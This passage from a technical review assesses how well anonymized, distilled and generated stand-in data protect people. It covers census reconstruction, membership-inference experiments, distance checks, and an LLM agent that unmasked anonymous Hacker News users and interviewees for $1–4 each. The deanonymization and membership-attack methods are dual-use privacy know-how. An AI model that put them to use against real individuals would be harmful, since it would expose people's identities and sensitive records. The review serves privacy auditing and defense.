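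The Bureau responded to the attack by adding random noise to its 2020 figures. When Abowd and colleagues applied the new method to the 2010 data, the attack's accuracy on unusual residents fell to about 22 percent, roughly the same as proportional guessing. Swapping half of all households between locations instead left the attack right 76 percent of the time.

But the government has since reversed its policy. The Department of Commerce's order *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) took effect in June and governs the U.S. Census Bureau's new publications. According to the Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the order bans added noise, record swapping and synthetic data because of concerns that noise made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. The Bureau may still publish coarser figures or, as a last resort, withhold some. In NPR's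 *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), Abowd, formerly the Bureau's chief scientist, predicts that relying on coarser figures will "reduce the level of detail drastically". The order does not stop a company from giving synthetic data to an auditor.

### Language models and anonymous text

Attacks like the one on Netflix need structured data. Identifying the author of ordinary text used to take a skilled person hours of searching, which protected most people because nobody would go to the trouble. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used language models to do this work in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*.

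Researchers began with 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose identities they knew because the users had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarized each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each user from the summary. It named 226 people correctly (67 percent) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

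Lermen and colleagues also tested their agent on real interviews. Anthropic had published 125 conversations with scientists about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. Another researcher, Li, had already tried to identify the scientists in 24 of these and identified six. The agent tried to identify 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. It named 11, and the researchers judged nine of the names to be right, though they could not fully verify this.

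A larger test tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts with the names removed. A model summarized each account, and software shortlisted the 100 summaries most similar to each LinkedIn profile. A second model picked the best candidate or none, and a stronger one checked the choice and rated its confidence. With the confidence threshold set so that 99 percent of the answers given were right, the system found 45 percent of the people, compared with 0.1 percent for a version of the Netflix attack.

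These success rates would probably be lower for people who are trying to stay anonymous, because someone who links a forum account to LinkedIn has little reason to hide personal details in posts. On the other hand, the researchers used models from late 2025, and current ones are more capable.

Lermen and colleagues say that the models use the same clues a skilled investigator would, but at much lower cost. Each attempt costs $1 to $4, so an attacker could try a thousand people for a few thousand dollars, without first deciding who is worth the effort. A developer who removes the names from chat logs or forum posts before showing them to an auditor can therefore no longer count on the writers staying anonymous.

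### How far the cases generalize

These releases are not a random sample, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of anonymous releases an attacker could break. Researchers look for datasets that seem vulnerable, and failed attacks are less likely to be published or to make the news. The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* argues that Sweeney's work should not be read as a case against removing identifiers in general. The cases do show that publishers can be wrongly confident that their data is anonymous, as Netflix was.

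Outsiders have actually named few people. Sweeney identified one governor, and Narayanan and Shmatikov identified two IMDb users. The larger figures come from simulations, from forum users who had already made their identities public, or from a government agency that could check its guesses against confidential answers.

Anyone could download the Netflix ratings, but an auditor can sign a contract that forbids re-identification and can work only on the developer's computers. The developer can sue an auditor who breaks the contract, which makes a deliberate attack less likely. But the contract does not bind a thief who steals the auditor's files, and it does not prevent honest mistakes. For example, publishing a report with exact counts for very small groups could expose people in the same way as the census tables.

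### What carries over to stand-ins

The attack on Weld should fail against synthetic data. A search for his birth date, sex and ZIP code might find a matching record, but the diagnosis in it would be invented. The Netflix attack would also fail, because no synthetic record contains one real subscriber's history.

This protection disappears if the stand-in's records still correspond to individual people, as when a generative model reproduces a memorized record or a distilled image is only a slightly altered photograph. A developer might also make artificial text by having a model paraphrase each original document, but Lermen and colleagues' agent identified people from summaries of their posts, so a paraphrase could also reveal the original author.

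The census attack is a more serious warning, because the Bureau had not published individual records for these small areas. The rebuilt file is a kind of artificial dataset, since software made up records until they fit the published tables. For 97 million people, only one set of records fit, and it matched the Bureau's confidential file except for exact ages. A generator that had to match the same tables exactly would produce the same records. Generated data can therefore expose the originals, and the risk depends on how precisely it reproduces them, especially for small groups, which are often the groups an auditor most wants to know about.

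An attacker who cannot link or rebuild records may still be able to work out whether a person's record was in the data, which is called membership inference. Narayanan and Shmatikov's program could usually detect whether a person was in the Netflix data, because it found no convincing match once they had removed that person's record. An attacker who has only a stand-in must look for subtler signs that a particular record was used to make it. An attacker might also use a stand-in for attribute inference, working out an unknown fact about a known person, such as a diagnosis. By Abowd and colleagues' rule, this is a leak only if the guess is better than it would have been without that person's record.

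Average results can hide both kinds of leak, as the overall figure did in the census attack. Thakur and colleagues' membership attack performed close to chance on average, but a patient with a rare combination of traits may still have been exposed.

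## Attack experiments on distilled data

Dong and colleagues, who also compared distilled faces with their nearest originals, started the argument over whether distilled data resists membership inference. They claimed that distillation both makes training more efficient and protects the people in the data, giving "privacy for free". Their paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2022. Three other researchers published a rebuttal the same year.

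Dong and colleagues considered a company that distills its customers' photographs and sends the distilled set to a server. The server's operator does the job as agreed but wants to know whether a particular photograph was among the originals. The operator has the distilled set and the model trained on it, knows what kind of photographs the originals were, and has unlimited computing power. An auditor who received a distilled stand-in would be in much the same position.

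### An attack advantage near zero

Dong and colleagues used three image collections: CIFAR-10, celebrity faces, and FashionMNIST, which contains small grayscale pictures of clothing. They split each collection randomly into two halves, distilled one half (the members) and set the other aside (the non-members). The distilled sets were between 0.2 and 2 percent the size of the originals. The researchers then trained a classifier on each distilled set and attacked the classifier in two ways.

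A model usually makes smaller errors on examples it has learned from, so in the simple attack, the attacker shows the classifier a photograph and guesses "member" if the error is below some threshold. In the stronger attack, called LiRA, the attacker first repeats the whole procedure up to 256 times on random halves of the data, so that each photograph is a member in about half of the runs. From these runs, the attacker learns how confident a classifier tends to be about each photograph when it is a member and when it is not, and then checks which case the real classifier fits better.

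When distillation started from random noise, neither attack worked. The simple attack's advantage ranged from −1.8 to 1.3 points across three distillation methods. For feature matching on CIFAR-10, with a distilled set 1 percent of the original size, it was 1.06 ± 1.20 points. In every test, LiRA ranked a random member above a random non-member less than 51 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

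When distillation started from real photographs, however, the simple attack could tell those photographs from others that had also gone into the distillation, with an advantage of 42 to 68 points on CIFAR-10 and 17 to 53 points on faces. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this leak, so their claim covers only originals that did not serve as starting images.

The attacks also targeted only the classifier, although the imagined attacker has the distilled images too. For comparison, Dong and colleagues trained a classifier on artificial faces from a generative model, and the simple attack had no advantage there either. But when they attacked the generative model itself, the advantage was 23 points. An attack on a classifier can therefore miss leakage from the source of its training images. They did not run a comparable direct attack on the distilled images, which are what an auditor would receive.

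### The corrected baseline

To show that distillation helps, Dong and colleagues compared it with training on 1 percent of the photographs, picked at random. On CIFAR-10, the simple attack's advantage was 92.8 points against this baseline and about 1 point against distillation.

Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022) found in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"* that the two numbers came from different tests. For distillation, the attacker had to tell all members from non-members. For the baseline, the attacker had the far easier task of telling the few photographs the classifier had trained on from an equal number it had never seen. Nearly all members are never used to train the baseline classifier, so an attacker can only guess about them. When Carlini and colleagues ran the baseline through the same test as distillation, the attacker's advantage was 1.6 points. Distillation's 1.06 ± 1.20 is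 not a statistically significant improvement on that.

They add that no attack on this baseline could be expected to gain more than 2 points. An attacker who recognized every selected photograph and guessed about the rest would have an advantage equal to the share of members selected. (That share would be 1 percent if the subset were 1 percent of the members, so they presumably mean 1 percent of the whole collection, of which the members are half.)

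The corrected baseline scores within 2 points of perfect secrecy, yet an auditor who received it as a stand-in would have hundreds of real photographs, with no protection for the people in them. A score of 1 point for distilled images therefore can't show that they are safe to hand over.

Carlini and colleagues also dispute that distillation protects privacy without reducing accuracy. The table compares distillation on CIFAR-10 with differentially private training, which adds noise at each step of training on the originals. Other researchers had already published the models in the last two rows.

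| Method | Accuracy | Guaranteed ε | Attack advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature matching, 1 percent set | 59% | none | 1.06 ± 1.2 |
| Private training, same network | 61% | 8 | 2.8 ± 0.8 |
| Same network, too little noise for a guarantee | 77% | none | 3.0 ± 1.0 |
| Private training, published in 2020 | 64% | 2 | under 0.8 |
| Private training, published in 2022 | 66% | 2 | under 0.8 |

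Ordinary training without protection reaches more than 96 percent accuracy. Carlini and colleagues consider the differences in attack advantage to be within the margin of error. By their account, distillation therefore gives lower accuracy than private training, resists attacks no better, and offers no privacy guarantee.

This is a strong reply to Dong and colleagues, who wanted to train classifiers privately. It is less decisive for audits, because private training produces a model, and an auditor who wants to study the data needs a dataset. A later section covers the closer alternatives, which are private generators and distillation with built-in differential privacy.

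### The bound of order m/n

Dong and colleagues supported their experiments with a mathematical argument about feature matching with a linear network. In that case each distilled image is its starting image plus a shift that depends on the average of the originals. Take a class of n originals and remove one that did not serve as a starting image. If no image is larger than B, the class average moves by at most 2B/n, and each of the m distilled images moves by the same amount. Suppose that moving an image by one unit changes a model's error on it by at most L. The model's total error on the distilled set then changes by at most

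m × L × 2B/n = 2LB × m/n.

Dong and colleagues next assume that training picks a model at random, with probability proportional to e^(−total error). A small change in the total error then changes these probabilities only a little. They conclude that removing one record changes the distribution of trained models by an amount of order m/n. For 500 images distilled from 50,000, m/n is 0.01.

Carlini and colleagues object that this assumption already provides the privacy. Picking a model at random in this way is the exponential mechanism, a standard differentially private procedure. Training that way would give a privacy guarantee without any distillation, with ε equal to twice the range of the error. They consider the assumption unrealistic for actual training. They are also not surprised that a procedure using only the average of the originals reveals little about most of them, and they point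 out that such a procedure can't produce useful training images.

Audits face a further problem because the bound covers only a model trained on the distilled set, not the set itself. In the linear case, the average of the distilled images exactly equals the average of the originals. An attacker who has the distilled images and knows every original except one can recover the missing image by multiplying that average by the number of originals and subtracting the known ones. Few real attackers know that much, but differential privacy is meant to withstand one who does. The random choice of model in Dong and colleagues' argument gives no protection against this attack, which doesn't need a model.

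### What an average can hide

Carlini and colleagues use an example to show that an attack's average accuracy can hide a group of people whom it exposes completely. Suppose there are 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and a tenth of each belong to a recognizable group, such as people with a rare disease. The attack is always right about this group and right half the time about everyone else.

| | Members flagged | Non-members flagged |
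|---|---|---|
| The small group | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Everyone else | 450 of 900 | 450 of 900 |
| Total | 550 of 1,000 | 450 of 1,000 |

The attack is right 55 percent of the time overall, an advantage of 10 points, even though it fully exposes everyone in the small group. Likewise, an advantage of 1 point could come from fully exposing 1 percent of the members, or 250 people out of 25,000.

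Dong and colleagues' LiRA results are some evidence that the attack did not expose a small group of photographs in their experiments. If it had, it could have flagged those photographs with hardly any false alarms. But at false positive rates around 1 in 10,000, its true positive rate stayed close to its false positive rate. This result is more informative than the average advantage, though it applies only to one attack on the classifier.

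They also turned the LiRA results into a measured ε. Differential privacy with a given ε (and no allowance for exceptions) limits any attack to

true positive rate / false positive rate ≤ e^ε.

ε must be at least the logarithm of the ratio an attack achieves. In the example above, the ratio is 55/45, or about 1.22, and its logarithm is 0.2, so ε is at least 0.2. Someone who misread this lower bound as "ε = 0.2" would think the data had very strong protection.

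For feature matching on FashionMNIST, Dong and colleagues reported a measured ε of 2.30, which they compared with the guaranteed ε of private generators. With training sets 1 percent of the original size, models trained on the distilled images reached 85 percent accuracy, while models trained on the output of two private generators reached 52 to 55 percent. Dong and colleagues note that measured and guaranteed ε are not equivalent, but they argue that the measured value can serve as a yardstick if membership inference is the only threat.

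Carlini and colleagues reply that the comparison is misleading, because a measured ε is only a lower bound on the true ε. A better attack could raise it, however many others have failed. A guaranteed ε limits every attack, including those not yet invented. They add that Dong and colleagues read their value off a single point of one attack's results, without the statistical tests that earlier work used to rule out chance results. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.30, so at that point the attack flagged ten times as large a share of members as of non-members. Since LiRA was otherwise close to guessing, this probably happened where it flagged only a handful of images, and a few lucky guesses could change the ratio substantially.

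To show a worst case, Carlini and colleagues built two versions of CIFAR-10 that differed by one photograph. The first version kept only one photograph from a particular class, and the second kept two. They distilled both versions many times, starting from random noise, and trained classifiers on the distilled data. By querying a classifier about the extra photograph, the attacker could always tell which version its training data came from.

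When the class had only one or two originals, distillation had nobody else's photograph to blend in. This case is artificial, but a guarantee has to cover it, and less extreme versions occur in practice. A hospital's data may contain only a few patients with some diagnosis, and a face-recognition dataset has a separate class for each person.

### How many originals go into each distilled image

Two other studies seem to disagree about whether distillation prevents membership inference. Zhou, Nezhadarya and Ba (2022), in *Dataset Distillation using Neural Feature Regression*, present distillation as a defense. *A Comprehensive Study on Dataset Distillation* (2023), a benchmark of several methods, disputes their conclusion by name and reports that distillation does not inherently protect privacy. Differences in how many originals went into each distilled image explain most of the disagreement.

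The benchmark used 40 to 400 CIFAR-10 photographs per class and always distilled them to ten images per class. The table shows how often the attack ranked a random member above a random non-member when distillation started from random noise. Guessing would give 50 percent. The third method, IDC, is a form of gradient matching that packs four smaller pictures into each distilled image.

| Originals per class | Originals per distilled image | Gradient matching | Feature matching | IDC | Ten random originals, perfect attack |
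|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 73.7% | 75.1% | 86.5% | 62.5% |
| 80 | 8 | 63.4% | 63.6% | 69.9% | 56.3% |
| 200 | 20 | 55.1% | 55.2% | 59.1% | 52.5% |
| 400 | 40 | 52.4% | 52.4% | 54.6% | 51.3% |

The last column is calculated rather than taken from the benchmark. It shows the most an attacker could achieve if the classifier had trained on ten of the real photographs, chosen at random. With 40 originals, the attacker would at best recognize those ten and guess about the other 30, which gives 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5 percent.

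Every distilled set did worse than this. If the benchmark's non-members came from the same collection as the members, training on distilled images revealed more, on average, about who was in the data than training on ten of the actual photographs would have. Distillation uses some information from everyone's images, while a random subset exposes a few people completely and the rest not at all. The gap is large with four originals per distilled image. With 40, it is only about a point for gradient and feature matching, which may be noise, since the benchmark gives no margins of error.

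IDC leaked the most. The attack scored 98.1 percent when IDC started from real photographs, with 40 originals per class. Ten images with four pictures each can hold 40 pictures, so the set could have included a shrunken copy of every original.

The score for gradient matching also rose with the number of classes. With 80 originals per class, it was 49.8 percent for two classes, 52.5 percent for five and 61.9 percent for ten. According to the benchmark, a model with more classes gives more numbers in each answer, so the attacker learns more about the model's internal state.

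Zhou and colleagues distilled 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset to 500 images, or 20 originals per distilled image. They then ran five standard attacks on models trained on the distilled images.

| Training data | Accuracy | Attack scores |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 real digits | 99.2% | 97–100% |
| 500 real digits chosen at random | 96.8% | 50–55% |
| 500 digits, gradient matching | 98.5% | 50–54% |
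| 500 digits, feature matching | 98.3% | 50–54% |
| 500 digits, Zhou and colleagues' method | 98.5% | 51–53% |

At the same ratio of 20 to 1, the benchmark's scores for gradient and feature matching were about 55 percent. The two studies therefore found nearly the same thing, and the different images and attacks could easily explain the remaining gap. They differ mostly in emphasis. Zhou and colleagues stress the contrast with training on the full dataset, while the benchmark stresses the sets made from few originals. The benchmark's unqualified claim that distillation can't help is stronger than its own results for 400 originals per class support.

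But the second row undercuts Zhou and colleagues' interpretation, just as Carlini and colleagues' corrected baseline does. Models trained on 500 random real digits resisted the attacks about as well as models trained on distilled ones, so most of the protection came from training on a small dataset. Distillation's benefit was higher accuracy, since its models made about half as many mistakes.

The ratio of originals to distilled images is therefore one of the first things to ask about a distilled stand-in. A ratio of several hundred to one leaves little room for information about any single original, at least on average and in classes with many members. Larger distilled sets have much lower ratios. The set that matched the full CIFAR-10, with 1,000 images per class, has only five originals per distilled image, close to the ratio at which the benchmark found the most leakage.

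### The Information Revelation Attack

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attack those larger sets in *Turning Black Box into White Box*. They tested five methods that use trajectory matching, which steers a model trained on the distilled set along the same path as a model trained on the originals. They argue that an attacker can therefore train on the distilled images to get a model with parameters similar to those of the developer's model, and then examine its internals.

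The Information Revelation Attack has three stages. In the first, the attacker works out how the developer made the distilled set by training a model on it, recording how the error falls with each pass, and comparing this curve with thousands of curves from sets made in known ways. The attacker identified the right combination of distillation method and network type from 20 options more than 75 percent of the time in most tests, compared with 5 percent for guessing. The right answer was always among the options, which may not be true if a developer uses an in-house method. Still, a developer who regards its network design as a trade secret might not want an auditor to be able to run this test.

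The second stage is membership inference. The attacker feeds photographs to the local model and passes the outputs of all its layers, not just the last, to a second network that classifies each photograph as a member or non-member. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 when the developer used ResNet18, a common image-recognition network, to distill. The last column is the share of members that the attack caught while wrongly flagging 1 in 1,000 non-members.

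| Method | Model accuracy, 100 and 1,000 images per class | Correct membership guesses, 100 and 1,000 images per class | Members caught, 1,000 images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTT | 54.6%, 64.3% | 70%, 82% | 19.9% |
| FTD | 67.5%, 77.8% | 80%, 89% | 54.1% |
| SeqMatch | 70.5%, 77.9% | 83%, 84% | 42.9% |
| DATM | 76.4%, 82.5% | 93%, 94% | 72.7% |
| SelMatch | 78.2%, 83.2% | 88%, 94% | 74.8% |

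DATM produced the distilled set that was as good as the full CIFAR-10. Guessing correctly 94 percent of the time is an advantage of 88 points, compared with Dong and colleagues' 1 point. The attack generally did better on sets that were more useful for training. It did less well on harder collections, with at most 83 percent correct guesses on CIFAR-100 and 79 percent on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

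The design of the test leaves it unclear whether these numbers measure membership, though they would be alarming if they did. Chen and colleagues distilled 80 percent of the training photographs and put the other 20 percent into the attacker's auxiliary data "as the member samples". Taken literally, this means that the photographs they counted as members were never distilled, so the distilled set could not contain information specific to them.

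Chen and colleagues do not state where the non-members came from, and their appendix does not settle the question. The non-members most likely came from the separate collection listed as auxiliary data for each test. For CIFAR-10 this is CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes. If the non-members had been other CIFAR-10 photographs, nothing would have distinguished them from members that had not been distilled, and the attack should have scored about 50 percent.

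So the attack may largely have learned to tell CIFAR-10 photographs from CINIC-10 photographs. Collections from different people can differ in sharpness, cropping or compression, and a network can learn these differences. Such an attack would classify any CIFAR-10 photograph as a member, whether or not the developer had used it.

The description may also be wrong, and the tested members may have gone into the distilled set. Some of the score could then be real leakage, but nobody could tell how much if the non-members came from a different source than the members.

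Chen and colleagues' other findings fit both explanations. The attack improves as the distilled set becomes more useful, but a better set also produces a model with better features, which would help tell two collections apart. The attack's reliance on the model's inner layers also fits both. When the attacker used only the model's final answers, correct guesses on CIFAR-10 fell from 88 to 67 percent, and the share of members caught fell from 53.1 to 3.3 percent. A simple control would be to draw members and non-members at random from one collection, as Dong and colleagues did. Another would be to repeat the attack with a model trained on unrelated images and see whether the score drops.

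This stage also tests less than the attack's name suggests. Chen and colleagues used ResNet18 for the local model throughout, regardless of which network the developer had used, so the membership results do not depend on the first stage's guess.

The concern is still worth taking seriously. Models trained on real data often reveal which examples they were trained on, as Zhou and colleagues' scores of 97 to 100 percent for real digits show, and trajectory matching is designed to reproduce such models. Chen and colleagues' largest CIFAR-10 sets also had only four originals per distilled image, a ratio at which older methods leaked clearly in the benchmark. It would be surprising if sets like these leaked nothing, but 94 percent is not a reliable estimate of how much they leak.

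### Recovered images

In the third stage of the attack, Chen and colleagues try to reconstruct the originals. They train an image generator on the auxiliary photographs and use the local model to guide it. The guidance rewards the generator for images that the local model puts in the intended class and for images that would move the model's parameters in the way the distilled set does. The resulting pictures are realistic, and Chen and colleagues report a success rate of up to 95 percent on CIFAR-10.

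However, a generated picture counts as a recovered member if a classifier trained on the originals puts it in the right class. By this standard, any convincing new picture of a truck would count as a recovered original, even if that truck appears nowhere in the data. The success rates on the other collections, 52 to 63 percent on CIFAR-100 and 32 to 37 percent on Tiny ImageNet, likewise measure how recognizable the pictures are.

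They also measured how far each generated picture was from the nearest original, using a network's features instead of pixels. Guidance cut the distance from about 1,048 to 489 in one test. This shows that the pictures became more typical of their class, but they report no comparison with photographs left out of the distillation. If the generated pictures were just as close to those, the attack would have revealed what the class looks like but nothing about any particular photograph.

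None of these experiments recovered a record the way Carlini, Deng and others recovered InstaHide's private photographs. The benchmark's researchers did not attempt reconstruction because they assumed that distillation destroys too much information. That assumption is reasonable for a typical original when the distilled set is small, but not for the photographs that distillation starts from, which feature matching can leave barely altered.

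### Soft labels

A distilled set contains labels as well as images, and the labels can leak information too. Many recent methods use soft labels because they improve training. A soft label spreads its weight over several classes instead of assigning the image to just one. In one of Zhou and colleagues' distilled sets, for example, the label for the "girl" image puts almost equal weight on girl, woman, man, boy and baby.

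The weights are a risk because they reflect a model that learned from the originals and may have memorized some of them. *Causal-Privacy Audit Workflow for Synthetic and Distilled Data in Dropout Support* (Zheng, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work showing that soft labels can pass memorized knowledge to a second model, even about examples it never sees. If so, making the images in a stand-in safe would not be enough, since an auditor also receives the labels.

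Chen and colleagues suggest adding noise to the soft labels as a defense, and expect it to make the set less useful. They did not test this defense or measure how much of their attack's success came from the labels. Replacing soft labels with ordinary ones would also make some sets less useful. Zhou and colleagues found that learned labels may be unnecessary for simple datasets with few classes but are crucial for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

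### Student records and text

All the attacks above were on small images, at most 64 by 64 pixels. Tables of personal records are closer to what many auditors would examine, but there is less evidence about them. Thakur and colleagues' attack on condensed patient records, described earlier, performed near chance. Zheng and colleagues examined the records of 4,424 university students, including family background, debts and unpaid tuition. They distilled 80 percent of the records into 1,000 artificial students, one for about every 3.5 originals, and held back the rest. They also made artificial students with three kinds of generative model, one designed for differential privacy.

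One test for leaks measured the distance from each artificial student to the nearest real student used to make the data and to the nearest one held back. An artificial student who is much closer to the first may carry a trace of that person. Of all the artificial datasets, the distilled one stayed closest to the records used to make it. The raw distances are hard to interpret because four times as many students were used as were held back, so the nearest used student would tend to be closer anyway. But that applies to every dataset in the comparison, so the ranking is still informative.

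Zheng and colleagues describe the average results of their other checks, for exact copies and for membership, as "broadly reassuring". They call the evaluation a screen for release decisions, not a full attack-based audit, and they did not run LiRA or any similar attack. They consider distilled records suitable for controlled use inside an institution but advise against releasing them widely without further safeguards. Sharing the records with an auditor bound by a contract falls somewhere between these two uses.

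None of these experiments used text, let alone the amounts that language models learn from, so their figures can't be carried over directly. A text collection that large would probably have a very high ratio of originals to distilled examples, and a high ratio kept average leakage low for images. But text contains phone numbers, passwords and other short strings that are damaging to reveal even once, and average leakage would be a poor measure of that risk.

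## Attack experiments on synthetic data from generative models

Researchers have also tried membership inference on generated data, mostly tables of personal records and, more recently, text. An auditor would normally receive the generated data without the generator, so the most relevant attacks are those that need only the generated data.

### How an attacker tests for a record

Suppose an attacker has a woman's hospital record and a developer's table of generated patients, and wants to know whether the generator was trained on her record. In the more powerful kind of attack, the attacker imitates the developer. The attacker collects similar patient records, draws many random datasets from them, and adds the woman's record to half of the datasets. The attacker trains a generator, called a shadow model, on each dataset and generates a table from each. The attacker then trains a classifier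 to tell the tables made with her record from those made without it, and applies it to the developer's table.

The classifier works from a summary of each table. Early attacks used averages, histograms and correlations. A later one, extended-TAPAS, counts how many generated records match the target on random subsets of attributes. If the target is a woman over 80 from a certain county, for example, it might count the generated records of women over 80 from that county. If a rare combination like this appears more often when her record is in the training data, the classifier can detect the difference.

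The attacker has to repeat all of this for every target. *ReMIA* (Scassola, Coser and Saccani, 2026) notes that one such study needed 75,000 records to test attacks on datasets of 1,000.

With less computation, an attacker can look for generated records that cluster unusually close to the target. If 12 of 10,000 generated patients closely resemble the woman, but only 4 of 10,000 real patients from a similar hospital do, the generator has probably learned from her record. The comparison with real patients is necessary because a common type of patient would have many close matches anyway. This attack requires similar data but no shadow models.

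### Outliers

Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022), in *Synthetic Data*, ran the first systematic test of such attacks on generated tables. They trained several kinds of generator on datasets of 1,000 records from Texas hospital data and from Adult, an extract from the 1994 US census that researchers often use for testing. They then attacked the output with shadow models. For comparison, they considered an attacker who has the originals and can look up the target. That attacker is always right, which is an advantage of 100 points. A perfectly safe stand-in would reduce the attacker's advantage to zero.

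The amount of protection varied greatly from record to record, and outliers, meaning people with rare or extreme values, had the least. A generator is trained on many ordinary patients, so leaving one out changes little. But the training data may contain only one 95-year-old with a certain rare disease, so everything the generator learns about such patients comes from her. Stadler and colleagues also found the protection hard to predict, because a developer can't know in advance which details of the originals a generator will preserve or whom those details will expose.

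The experiments also tested attribute inference, in which an attacker who knows everything about a person except one fact guesses that fact from patterns in the generated table. By the rule that Abowd and colleagues applied to the census, many good guesses of this kind are not leaks. The danger is again greatest for outliers, because their own records may have created the pattern.

In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) measured how unevenly the risk is spread. They attacked each of 1,000 people from the Adult dataset, using a generator called BayNet that models which attributes depend on which. The attacker had to tell synthetic datasets made with a person's record from datasets made without it. Given a random pair with one dataset of each kind, guessing would rank them correctly half the time. The attack ranked at least 80 percent of pairs correctly for 54 people and at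 least 60 percent for 200 people, including those 54. For the other 800, it did little or no better than guessing. A standard score for identifying vulnerable outliers missed many of the 200, so a developer who protected only the outliers it flagged would leave others exposed.

### Distance to the closest record

Few developers run attacks like these, because training hundreds of generators is expensive. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) reports that they most often check distance to the closest record instead. The developer measures how far each generated record is from the most similar original, and does the same for real records held out of training. The dataset passes if the generated records are no closer to the originals than the held-out records are. Zheng and colleagues ran a similar test on student records.

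For example, suppose the three originals are a 34-year-old American, a 51-year-old American and a 67-year-old Dutchman. The distance between two records is the difference in age, plus 1 if the countries differ.

| Record | Age | Country | Distance to closest original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out | 36 | US | 2 |
| Held-out | 50 | US | 1 |
| Held-out | 60 | US | 8 |
| Generated | 31 | US | 3 |
| Generated | 54 | US | 3 |
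| Generated | 45 | Netherlands | 7 |

The check usually compares the 5th percentile of each set of distances, but with three records the smallest distance is enough. The smallest distance to an original is 3 for the generated records and 1 for the held-out records, so the dataset passes. But "Netherlands" appears in the generated data because of a single original record. Anyone who knows that only one Dutchman could be in the original data can now infer that he is in it. The check misses this because the generated Dutch person is 22 years younger than the real one, and the original closest to the generated person is an American.

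Yao and colleagues found this leak in practice. Only one of the 48,842 people in the Adult dataset has "Holland-Netherlands" as a native country. When they trained CTGAN, a neural-network generator, on data that included this person, the country appeared in 92 percent of the synthetic datasets. It never appeared when they left the person out. All of these datasets passed the distance check.

Yao and colleagues made more than 10,000 synthetic datasets, using three generators and three collections of records. In seven of the nine combinations, every dataset passed both the distance check and a stricter version that added two related measures. In the worst combination, 12 percent failed the stricter version, but excluding those datasets made no real difference to the attacks' success. The attacks revealed substantial leakage in most combinations, though they targeted the 100 records in each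 that looked most vulnerable.

The check can also raise false alarms. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* notes that if real people are very similar, good synthetic records will be close to some of them even though no single person had much influence on the synthetic data. The check is still worth running to catch outright copying, because a distance of zero shows that the generator has reproduced an original exactly, as *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) explains. But passing it is weak evidence of safety, and companies have treated it as stronger evidence than it is. Yao and colleagues' examples include MOSTLY AI, whose software NVIDIA used in its mortgage demonstration. Researchers still use the check too. *TabKDE* (2026), which presents a new generator, assesses privacy by comparing synthetic records' distances to training and held-out records.

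### Diffusion models and false alarms

Diffusion models now generate tables as well as images. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to attack table-generating models, held by the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI institute. Each model was trained on 20,000 transactions from a Czech bank, and the organizers supplied 30 shadow models for practice. The 71 participants submitted more than 700 entries. The table shows the share of members (records used in training) that the best attack identified while wrongly flagging 10 percent of non-members, a rate at which guessing would identify 10 percent of members.

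| Data | Attacker has generated records only | Attacker also has the model |
|---|---|---|
| Single table | 25% | 46% |
| Several linked tables | 23% | 35% |

Withholding the model therefore helps a good deal. A false positive rate of 10 percent is also too high for most real attacks. Suppose a dataset covers 100 of a town's 10,000 residents and an attacker tests every resident. At the single-table rates, the attacker would correctly flag 25 of the 100 people in the dataset and wrongly flag 990 of the 9,900 who are not.

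Yao and colleagues tested the winning attack under a stricter standard, counting how many members it could identify before its first mistake. They made ten datasets with each of two diffusion models, all of which passed the distance check, and tested 200 members and 200 non-members for each dataset. With only the generated records, the attack identified more than 5 percent of members for most datasets and more than 10 percent, or 20 people, for some. Random guessing would identify about one member before the first mistake. With access to the model as well, the attack identified more than 20 percent of members for all ten datasets made with TabDDPM, one of the two models.

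But 200 non-members are too few to establish a false positive rate far below 1 percent, so an attacker searching a whole city might still wrongly identify many people as members.

### Planted records in text

A developer can also make a stand-in for text by training a language model on the originals and having it write new documents. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, tested how much such documents reveal to someone without access to the model. For each of two collections, one of movie review excerpts and one of news articles, they prepared 1,000 test records, called canaries, and planted about half of them among the originals, 12 times each. They then trained the language model Mistral-7B on the combined texts and had it write as many new texts as there were originals.

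The attack counts which words follow which in the generated text and uses the counts to estimate how likely each canary's wording is. It then compares this estimate with the average for four reference models, two of which were trained on that canary. The table shows the share of planted canaries that the attack detected while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others.

| Canaries | Attacker has generated text only | Attacker has the model |
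|---|---|---|
| Real movie review excerpts | 10.4% | 14.8% |
| Unusual machine-written reviews | 4.2% | 97.2% |
| Real news articles | 5.0% | 94.1% |
| Unusual machine-written news | 4.9% | 95.5% |

Guessing would catch 1 percent, so the generated text leaks, though usually far less than the model. Meeus and colleagues estimate that a canary must occur 8 to 16 times as often to be as exposed through the text as through the model. Most personal records occur once, so these results overstate the risk for the typical person. They are more realistic for an email signature or a form letter that recurs throughout a collection.

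A reader would not notice this leakage in the generated text. In one test, an average of 29.6 word pairs from a 50-word canary also appeared in the generated reviews when the model had trained on that canary, compared with 28.0 when it had not. Eight-word sequences from a canary almost never appeared in either case.

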